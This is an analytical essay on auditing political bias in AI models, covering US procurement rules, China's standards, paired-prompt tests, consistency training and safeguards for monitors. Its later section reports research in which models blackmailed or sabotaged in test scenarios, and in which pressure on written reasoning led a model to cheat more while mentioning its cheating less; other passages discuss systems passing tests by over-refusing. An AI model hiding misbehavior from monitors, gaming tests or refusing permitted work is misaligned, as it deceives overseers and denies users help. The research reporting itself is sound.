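Several of these steps happened in the United States within a year. In November 2025 Anthropic published even-handedness scores for models from five companies, which readers could treat as a ranking. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) connected the scores to a political dispute. President Trump had signed an order against "woke AI" that July, and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. In December the White House budget office issued purchasing guidance that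 mentioned paired political prompts as an example of a bias test. By March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, had drafted a contract clause that would let the government run its own bias tests.

This sequence does not prove that each step caused the next. Fortune corrected Roytburg's article because Anthropic began training Claude to be even-handed in early 2024, well before the order. But a measure that companies had chosen for themselves now affected whether they could sell to the government.

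### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order argues that Americans of all ages will learn from AI, and that ideology built into a model can distort what they learn. It gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. A third put avoiding "misgendering" ahead of stopping a nuclear apocalypse. The first two complaints are about accuracy and equal treatment, which many of the order's critics also value.

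The order allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order covers only government purchases and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

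The neutrality principle also has a large exception. Developers may build in partisan judgments if the user prompts them or can readily find out about them, and vendors can meet this condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Read literally, the exception would let a company sell the government a slanted model as long as it disclosed the slant.

However, the order names only one side's ideas as dogma. Its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and the order gives no conservative example. An official who used this list to search for violations would find progressive assumptions more easily than conservative ones. The two principles can also conflict because of the list. For example, a model that accurately summarized research on hiring discrimination might have to mention unconscious bias.

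If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

### What the budget office tells agencies to collect

On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The instructions rely on paperwork more than testing. For every language model they buy, agencies must request the acceptable use policy, summary documents such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

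An agency that wants more assurance can request system prompts, descriptions of content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The paired prompts appear in this part of the memo. The memo sets no passing score and does not require agencies to run tests. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

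That criticism is fair if the aim is to catch slanted models. But self-evaluation also limits the government's power over viewpoints, because the vendor chooses the questions and the grader. An agency that wanted to punish a particular opinion would have to find evidence of it in the vendor's documents or in users' complaints.

Under the memo, agencies should treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

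### A contract clause in three versions

GSA went further by giving the government a right to test. It published drafts of a contract clause in March and June 2026 and the final text in late September. The March draft is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a law firm's comparison, covers the June changes, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

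| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | Bans favoring dogmas, with DEI as the example | Bans favoring "ideological dogma" in general | Mostly drops the ban |
| Government tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | The same | Automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
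| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set for each contract | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or similar product that processes government data. It took effect on October 19, 2026, so there has been little time to see how officials use it.

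The final clause no longer requires a contractor to guarantee ideological neutrality, but it still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The government can then suspend the system without waiting for a breach. A company that wants to keep the government as a customer therefore has a reason to avoid anything an official might call ideological, even if the contract permits it.

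The contractor must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. This is in effect a legal duty to monitor drift. The March draft contained a similar duty but did not define bias or set a minimum size for the increase. Two contractors using different graders could therefore disagree about whether they had to report the same update.

The Pentagon followed with a memo dated October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory. It provides three templates, for choosing which documents to request, instructing bidders and writing contract terms, which each part of the department can adapt to the risk of a purchase. As under OMB's memo, the contractor supplies the evidence. Putting the "Unbiased AI Principles" into the contract lets officials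 enforce them like other terms. The Pentagon was therefore standardizing language about these principles three weeks after GSA had removed most of it.

### What the industry objected to

Many companies objected to undisclosed tests. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its methods only if it used them to justify terminating a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, argued that a vendor could work hard to follow the principles and still lose its contract because an official interpreted them differently. The tests could also change with a new administration, or after a company annoyed an official during negotiations. The association cited the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a reason to take that risk seriously.

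As the association acknowledged, the government has a good reason to keep its questions secret, because companies that know them can build a model to pass. As a compromise, the association proposed that the government disclose a general description of the benchmarks when the contract begins and not change it afterward. Vendors would then know what counts as a violation without seeing the questions.

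Even a fair test can lead officials to suspend compliant systems if they ignore random variation. Suppose an agency tests 100 prompts each month and suspends any system with more than three answers marked as ideological. A system whose true rate of such answers is 2 percent, below the limit, would fail about 14 percent of the monthly tests and have about an 84 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. Vendors would probably make their systems much more cautious than officials intended.

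Other objections concerned contractors' lack of control over the models they supply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) pointed out that many contractors only resell or integrate another company's model, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality and may learn about an update only from published release notes. The coalition also asked for a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct a violation. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for someone else's "probabilistic AI system".

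The June draft also prohibited contractors from intentionally introducing ideological judgments through methods such as the selection of training data. The association argued that this would put virtually all models in violation, because every developer has to select training data. That overstates the problem, since developers can select data without intending to promote an ideology. But proving that a developer did intend to would require evidence that audits of a model's answers rarely provide.

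The law firm Baker Botts raised a different problem with the March draft. Some state laws increasingly require companies to test for bias against demographic groups, and federal officials could treat those tests as ideological content. A company that follows a state law might then break the federal rule.

### Free speech on both sides

The government's best legal argument is that it is a customer. An agency that buys a chatbot for its staff can decide what the chatbot should do, just as it can decide what goes in its own brochures, and companies that dislike the terms can sell elsewhere. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on the condition that the funded programs did not counsel patients about abortion.

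The main objection is that a purchasing condition can control what a company does outside the purchase. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what the groups stood for outside the funded program. By analogy, an agency has a stronger legal case when it specifies the system prompt of its own chatbot than when it dictates how a company trains the model it sells to everyone.

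It therefore matters which version of a model the government tests. The March draft covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could in principle have complied by using a special system prompt for the government and leaving its public product alone. But maintaining two versions costs money, and separate training is harder to arrange than a separate prompt. The final clause still refers to efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model.

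In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that the government may not alter private speech merely to correct what it sees as a biased mix of views. Whether this protects AI models depends partly on whether their answers count as anyone's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, early in a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output was speech.

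Civil liberties groups welcomed GSA's final changes but still had concerns. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the model's developer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause gives officials less opportunity for "political weaponization", though they still have some room to pressure a vendor.

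### How China tests for approved values

China's rules cover services offered to the public, not just those the government buys. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve official values include democracy, freedom, patriotism and honesty. Few people would object to most of these words, so what the requirement means in practice depends on the tests used to check compliance.

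The February 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* explains how to run these assessments. The provider or an outside assessor compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The risks listed under core socialist values include inciting subversion of state power, damaging the country's image and undermining national unity. The assessor then samples at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

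Two further tests measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a set it is supposed to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. The model has to give acceptable answers on some political subjects.

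Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Providers that break the rules can be ordered to suspend the service. The rules appear to affect what users read. In AI Watchman's tests of topics censored on the Chinese web, DeepSeek refused far more often than GPT-5, though some or all of that difference could come from the company's other choices.

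The American rules are much milder than China's. They don't regulate the private market, companies can challenge them in court, and GSA weakened its clause after public criticism. China's standard gives more specific numbers, so providers at least know the pass mark. Both systems use a broad phrase, "ideological content" in the American rules and "core socialist values" in China's, whose meaning depends on who writes and grades the questions.

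### When one country's center becomes neutral

A monitor can also favor a political view unintentionally, for example by treating the midpoint between two parties in one country as neutral everywhere. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10 for how much of health care the state should fund, the two main parties are at 3 and 7 in country A, and at 7 and 9 in country B. A model trained to answer at 5 would look balanced in country A but would favor less public funding than either main party does in country B.

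The best-known tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, make this mistake easy to make because both draw mainly on US politics. Even an issue that looks familiar can divide another country's parties differently, as the question of a third legal gender does in Sweden.

US agencies have good reason to test for US politics, since they buy systems for American users. But the same result can mislead when a company uses it to describe its product worldwide. Separate tests for each country would help, but purchasing rules may discourage companies from adapting their models to local conditions. Under OMB's memo, an agency can ask a vendor to disclose any change it made to comply with another government's regulations. Disclosure is reasonable because the change might be censorship, but it can also make an ordinary local adjustment look suspicious.

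### When settled facts get two sides

If graders penalize one-sided answers, a developer can raise its score by adding an opposing argument to every answer. This improves an answer about the minimum wage but worsens one about who won the 2020 election. Such a rule can encourage answers like Gemini's in the Washington Post's test, which made a case for seizing foreign land.

The order's defenders can reply that truth-seeking prevents this, because the government wants accurate answers as well as neutral ones. GSA's final clause strengthens this reply by keeping accuracy and dropping most of the language about ideology. But the clause also requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "contradictory", and someone has to decide which information is reliable. If officials accept a discredited report as reliable, a model can fail for giving a correct answer that conflicts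 with it.

People who monitor a model can reduce the risk of enforcing a political view by separating factual questions from disputes about values before testing. Graders can then check factual answers against evidence and look for balance only in answers about values. Publishing the sorted list lets others criticize the monitors' judgment about which questions are factual.

### When a test lists only two sides

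A paired test can only measure fairness toward the positions it includes. If all the pairs were Democratic and Republican, a model could score 100 percent for even-handedness by writing excellent essays for both parties, even if it refused every request from libertarians, socialists and Christian democrats. A company that trained toward the score would have no reason to fix the refusals.

Opinion often divides into more than two camps, as the six viewpoints on gun control in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study showed. Calling a judgment "partisan" similarly directs attention to disputes between parties, so an assumption that both major parties share may never appear on the list.

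No test can include every view, and some views have so few supporters, or such poor evidence, that giving them equal space would mislead people. That is a good reason to limit the number of views, but not to stop at two. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' method of grouping people by their votes can let minority views appear without an official's approval, though it can still miss very small groups.

### When every system takes the same test

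One slanted system matters less if people can easily compare it with others. A shared benchmark weakens this protection, because companies that aim for the same score may adopt similar answers and the same blind spots. A buyer can cause this without demanding identical answers if it rewards one grader's idea of balance, because every developer will learn what that grader likes.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that eight models together covered many more viewpoints than the average model did alone. If all eight had given the same answers, their combined coverage would have been no better than a single model's. A benchmark could raise the average model's coverage and still leave users worse off if it removed the differences between systems.

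So far, high scores on one test have not made systems alike in other ways. In November 2025 the leading models from Google, xAI and Anthropic had nearly equal scores for even-handedness, but newer models from the same three companies differed widely in the Washington Post's test the following June. A narrow benchmark can leave plenty of room for differences. The order also instructs OMB to give vendors latitude to take different approaches. The danger grows when one test covers more of what a system does, or when several large buyers adopt it.

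If test questions are secret, a company can't copy the expected answers, but not knowing what will be tested encourages every company to avoid the same sensitive topics.

### When refusal is the safest way to pass

A company can pass a test for ideological content by blocking political questions. Suppose the test allows ideological content in at most 5 percent of 1,000 answers, and a system includes it in 80, or 8 percent. If 60 of those 80 answers come from the 300 most sensitive questions, the company can block those questions. That leaves 20 ideological answers, which is 2 percent of the original 1,000 and 2.9 percent of the 700 questions the system still answers. The system passes by either count, but users lose 300 answers, 240 of which had no ideological content.

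The America.gov chatbot's brief refusals to discuss the 2020 election show what users might see when monitoring enforces a political view, but they don't prove that purchasing rules caused the refusals.

The obvious remedy is to count refusals as failures too. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests already track refusals, and China's standard limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse. GSA's March draft went further and would have prohibited a system from refusing requests because of the company's discretionary policies. Pullin and colleagues considered that provision a significant practical concern for companies with built-in safety rules, and GSA removed it in June.

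If a test penalizes a model both for taking a side and for declining to answer, the model's safest reply to every question is to present both sides, even when the question has a settled answer. The test needs a separate measure of accuracy to avoid encouraging this false balance.

### The case against leaving models unmonitored

The best argument for measuring models' political answers despite these risks is that models will express some set of views anyway. If nobody checks, the views of the people who choose the training data, write the rules and rate the answers become the default for millions of users. This can happen without any political plan. Bhatia and colleagues' training experiments showed that even general-purpose training data can shift a model's stance on immigration.

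People inside a company may not notice such a lean, because an assumption they all share doesn't look like an opinion to them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that readers from both parties saw a left-leaning slant in most companies' models, which supports this concern. Companies can also change answers on purpose, as with the edit that shielded Elon Musk from criticism. Without outside monitoring, users would discover such changes only by luck.

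This argument refutes the idea that not measuring is neutral, but it supports measurement more clearly than it supports penalties. Readers of a published audit can reject its standard, repeat the test or choose another product. If the organization that writes the test can also suspend the system, the company has to satisfy that organization even when the test's standard is wrong.

The same concern applies to private companies. A company that writes and grades its own bias test, as OpenAI does, can build its unexamined views into the standard. If outside audits stopped, companies would still run these tests, but only they would see the results.

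## Responding to drift without imposing a position

A confirmed change in a system's answers doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. The possible responses are listed here from least to most intrusive:

| Response | Evidence needed | What it imposes |
|---|---|---|
| Record the change | An alarm and the stored answers | Nothing |
| Publish it | The same result in a fresh sample, after checks on the grader and software | Public pressure on the provider |
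| Ask the provider to explain it | Dates, examples and the part of the system that probably changed | A duty to answer |
| Restore the earlier version | Tests showing that the new version caused the change and that the old one is no worse in other ways | The past as a standard |
| Correct unequal treatment | A lasting gap between paired prompts that people on both sides accept as a fair pair | A choice of which positions to pair |
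| Retrain toward a position | On facts, strong evidence for the right answer. On values, no measurement is enough | The position itself |

A monitor should recommend the mildest response that solves the problem. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, is quick but brings back the old version's faults, including any slant. Retraining a model toward a particular answer is reasonable when it gets a fact wrong, such as the date of an election. But no audit can show that a model ought to support stricter gun permits, so a company that trains it to do so is making a political choice.

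### One alarm, from detection to decision

In a hypothetical example, a monitor asks a chat app to write letters to legislators, half supporting stricter gun laws and half opposing them. The monitor decided in advance to act only if the gap between the two refusal rates widens by more than 2 percentage points.

| Sample | Letters per side | Refusals, supporting | Refusals, opposing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
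| Baseline | 1,000 | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| After an update | 400 | 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| Fresh sample | 1,000 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| After a fix, published requests | 1,000 | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| After a fix, secret requests | 1,000 | 5% | 9% | 4 points |

After the update, the gap is 8 points wider than at baseline (95 percent confidence interval about 4 to 12). In the fresh sample it is 6 points wider (interval 3 to 9). Both intervals lie above the 2-point limit, so the monitor publishes the result and asks the provider for an explanation. It also reports that the developer interface shows no change, which suggests the cause is in the app.

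The provider replies that the update added a filter against requests for illegal weapon parts. Letters opposing stricter gun laws name particular guns more often, and the filter misclassifies some of them as such requests. Restoring the old version would close the gap, but the new filter stops 90 of 100 dangerous test requests and the old version stopped only 60. The provider therefore keeps the filter and adjusts it to let political letters through.

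On the published requests, the gap returns to 1 point. On the secret requests, which had the same refusal rates at baseline, it is still 3 points wider than before, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.9. The provider may have adjusted the filter to the published wording. The monitor keeps the case open and asks for a broader fix. It doesn't recommend retraining, because the share of the app's answers to direct questions about gun laws that were one-sided hardly changed, from 30 percent before the update to 31 percent after.

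### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Adjusting a filter won't remove unequal treatment that comes from the model itself. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove it through training. They looked for slant that is hard to see in a single answer. For instance, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to criticize specific doctrines instead.

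Their test pairs 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as socialism with capitalism. It asks why each is good, bad, right or wrong, in five wordings, which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. A judge model produces two scores:

- Sentiment consistency: the judge reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques, such as scare quotes or caveats used for only one side. It then grades the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
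- Helpfulness consistency: the judge grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

A model that hedges everything can do well on sentiment but not on helpfulness, and one that argues whatever the user asks can do the reverse. The helpfulness score averages the two sides and doesn't compare them. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100 percent, a model that fully helps the left and never helps the right scores 50 percent, the same as a model that partially helps both, so a monitor should also report a separate score for each side.

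Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards given to its answers. They used about 500 prompts for each goal. The helpfulness prompts asked how good or bad something was, and rewards ranged from −4 for the least helpful answers to +2 for direct, thoughtful ones.

The sentiment prompts were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers, called anchors, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge placed the new answer on a scale between the anchors and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was

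reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer at the midpoint gets 4 points for balance, an answer one step away gets 2, and an answer at either end gets 1. A substantive answer gets 3 points for helpfulness, an evasive one gets 1, and a broken or unhelpful one gets 0. Multiplying the two scores gives 12 for a balanced, substantive answer, 6 for a substantive answer with a slight slant, and 4 for a balanced but evasive one.

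The table compares the trained model with selected releases from four companies:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4 | 28.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.8% | 59.0% |
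| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The companies' models have not improved steadily. GPT-5.2 scored 36 points lower than GPT-5 on helpfulness, and GPT-5.5 recovered most of the loss. Claude 3 Opus had the best sentiment score of any company's model in the table and by far the worst helpfulness score, so its balance may have come partly from caution. The wording of the request also affects helpfulness scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent when asked to "argue that" something was good or bad, but 39 percent when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it was.

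GPT-5.5 judged all these answers, including its own. When Phan and colleagues repeated the grading with judges from three other companies, the trained Qwen model still had the highest average of the two scores. GPT-5.5 ranked first among six leading models when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other judges, although the top four were always close.

A system prompt did not achieve the same result. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment score by 11.5 points and lowered its helpfulness score by 11.9.

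### Whether equal treatment avoids choosing a position

Phan and colleagues argue that bias is inconsistency rather than strong opinion. By this definition, someone who hates cats is not biased against them if they hate all animals equally. Their method doesn't need anyone to label which political view is right. The helpfulness half of the training comes close to neutrality because it rewards the model for helping well with requests from both sides.

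But equal treatment is only fair if the two subjects are comparable. The test pairs "systemic racism" with "rugged individualism" and asks for arguments that each is good. A model that argues for individualism but declines to argue for racism can lose points on both measures, although few people on the left or right would call that political bias. Other pairs, such as empathy and logic, are not clearly political opposites.

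The sentiment half goes further, because it trains the model toward the midpoint between two anchors. If the left-wing anchor is mild and the right-wing one is strong, the midpoint lies to the right. Phan and colleagues audited the anchors and found that 97.6 percent of Gemini's pairs differed enough to be usable. The audit doesn't establish whether the two anchors are equally far from the center, and they acknowledge that an uneven pair would teach the model a skewed version of balance. They also dropped topics with no clear left-right divide in US or Western politics.

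The training also changed the positions the model expressed. Its choices between US policy proposals moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a left-right scale that puts Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, a rightward shift of about a sixth of the distance between them. The politicians' positions were simulated by an older AI model, so the distances are approximate. Phan and colleagues call the new preferences more centrist but concede that the midpoint on an issue "is not necessarily the consensus position". They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly, which would mean openly choosing a position.

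The method therefore belongs between the last two responses in the ordered list. A company that wants to impose less could use only the helpfulness training on pairs that both sides have approved, then check whether the model's policy preferences have changed. Phan and colleagues warn that a model trained only to help can argue uncritically for whatever the user wants, so the company would need to watch for that too.

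### When a company trains on the monitor's test

A correction can also make the monitor less reliable if the company trains the model on the monitor's test. The best evidence comes from research on AI misbehavior rather than politics. Anthropic researchers tested models with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, and its rate of misbehavior on the test fell from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

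However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on a different set of examples, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth as much text and did better on the audit. Training can therefore improve behavior broadly, but developers cannot tell from a high score on the original test whether it has.

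A penalty can also teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating on tasks became 61 percent less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention its cheating less often.

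If there were 100 cases of cheating at the start and 126 at the end, the number mentioned openly in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have reported an improvement. The same problem could plausibly occur with political slant, though neither experiment tested for it. A model penalized for phrases such as "I believe" could drop them and express the same slant through its choice of facts.

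The same concern applies to consistency training. Its helpfulness prompts use nearly the same wording as one of the test's five templates, and the sentiment judge used the same list of techniques in training and testing. Anthropic's paired prompts, which are worded differently, are a better check. The trained model's even-handedness on them rose from 82 to 98 percent. But they mainly measure whether both sides get help, so this result is weaker evidence that the hidden slant has gone.

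### Covering the range of reasonable views

Instead of moving a model toward a midpoint, a company can train it to represent more views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can do this:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
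- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked, for example by explaining how a libertarian might see a bill.
- Distributional pluralism: the model's answers, taken together, match how a chosen population would answer.

Steerable pluralism imposes the least, because the user chooses the perspective, but it doesn't determine what the model should answer when nobody chooses one. OpinionQA's representativeness score measures distributional pluralism, which requires choosing a population. Overton pluralism suits ordinary answers to disputed questions, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

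A model could cover every reasonable view by listing every view it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage, the share of people's views that an answer includes, with a second measure:

validity = views in the answer that people hold or find defensible / all views in the answer

Suppose people hold six views on gun control, and an answer presents five views, three of which are among the six. Its coverage is 3/6, or 50 percent, and its validity is 3/5, or 60 percent. An answer that lists 20 views, including all six, has 100 percent coverage but only 30 percent validity. Both measures depend on who proposed the six views and who judged them defensible, so the survey suggests letting the list vary between groups of people. A monitor could then report that an answer covers most of the views that urban residents consider reasonable but few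 of those that rural residents consider reasonable.

Newer tests collect people's views in different ways. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people to write and vote on statements. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which takes opinions from online discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups of opinions an answer expresses. This saves the cost of a survey, but people who post in discussions may not be typical, and the model may miss an opinion that the people who hold it would recognize in the answer.

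Companies can also train models to improve these scores. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to present more perspectives and tests them on the 60 questions from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark. The original judge instructions didn't suit such answers well, so the researchers also wrote a modified version, which they present as an adjusted setting rather than a replacement. A monitor should present any modified judge the same way, because if the score rises after both the model and the judge change, the increase can't be attributed to the model alone.

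### Rules for the monitor

The people who monitor a model can impose a view through their choices, so they need limits too. The most important limit is to separate the team that measures drift from the team that retrains the model. The measuring team reports which topics and kinds of request show a problem but keeps its test questions secret. The retraining team writes its own training examples, and the measuring team tests the retrained model on questions that neither the model nor its trainers have seen.

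The monitor also reports several reference points side by side. In the gun-law example, it would report the refusal gap, the share of one-sided answers, the number of factual errors and the comparison with the app's published rules, along with separate results for raters from opposing political camps. If a rater thinks a question was unfair, the monitor publishes the objection and recalculates the result without that question.

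Before publication, the monitor gives the provider a fixed period to reply, perhaps 14 days, and prints the reply but gives the provider no veto. Replies can improve an audit. For example, Anthropic objected to the Washington Post's 30-word limit, which later turned out to affect the results. But a provider could also use this period to patch the model's answers to the tested questions, so the monitor should sample the model again with new questions just before publishing.

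The topic list, the pairs, the alarm threshold and the choice of reference points each expire after a set period, such as two years, unless reviewers from the opposed camps renew them. Without an expiry date, a pairing that made sense in one election could still define balance long after the parties changed their positions.

Each safeguard has a cost and leaves a problem unsolved:

| Safeguard | Cost | Problem that remains |
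|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Slower repairs, because the trainers see fewer examples | Both teams may answer to the same executive or funder |
| Several reference points | No simple headline score | Readers can pick the result they like |
| Opposed raters | With three camps and three raters in each, 500 answers need 4,500 ratings | Someone chooses the camps, and all of them may share a mistake |
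| Published methods and dissent | Published questions can end up in training data | An objection may get less attention than the score |
| Provider's reply | Delay, which matters most just before an election | Outsiders may be unable to check the provider's explanation |
| Expiry dates | Extra testing to link old and new results | Renewal can become automatic |

For urgent errors, such as a wrong voting deadline, the monitor should publish at once and add the provider's reply later.

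### Access to current and retired systems

These rules only help a monitor that can test the product. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to create a safe harbor, a law protecting people who audit AI systems in the public interest, because social media companies gave researchers data intermittently and sometimes took legal action to discourage them. Such a law would reduce the risk of lawsuits, but it wouldn't by itself make a company provide test accounts or reveal its system prompt. Legislators would also have to define who qualifies, because a competitor could call bulk copying of a model's answers an audit.

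Cost is another barrier. Metaxa and Engler found that a monitor should repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Asking 10 systems 500 questions each week, with 20 repeats per question, would produce 5.2 million answers a year, and a second language would double that. A monitor that only needs an average for each topic can use more questions and repeat each one fewer times. Metaxa and Engler encourage companies to offer cheaper research access and propose that foundations and universities share monitoring infrastructure. Sharing would save money, but if every auditor used the same questions and graders, their agreement would no longer be independent evidence.

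Auditors should have access to the consumer app as well as the developer interface. A provider could offer research accounts that let auditors switch off memory, see which model gave each answer, and read a dated history of system prompts. The provider could still recognize these accounts and treat them differently, so auditors should compare some results with answers that volunteers get from ordinary accounts.

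Retired versions matter because a monitor may discover a problem only after the company has replaced the model. Phan and colleagues could compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.5 because they were able to run the same prompts on both. A company could keep each retired version available to approved auditors for a few years. That would tie up expensive hardware and keep a model with known security weaknesses in service. It also wouldn't recreate the old product unless the company had kept the filters, system prompt and search tool, and even then the web pages the search tool once found may have changed.

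A cheaper alternative is to run a large, varied set of questions on the full product just before retiring each model and deposit the answers with an independent archive. Auditors could later rescore those answers with new graders, but they would be limited to the questions in the original set.
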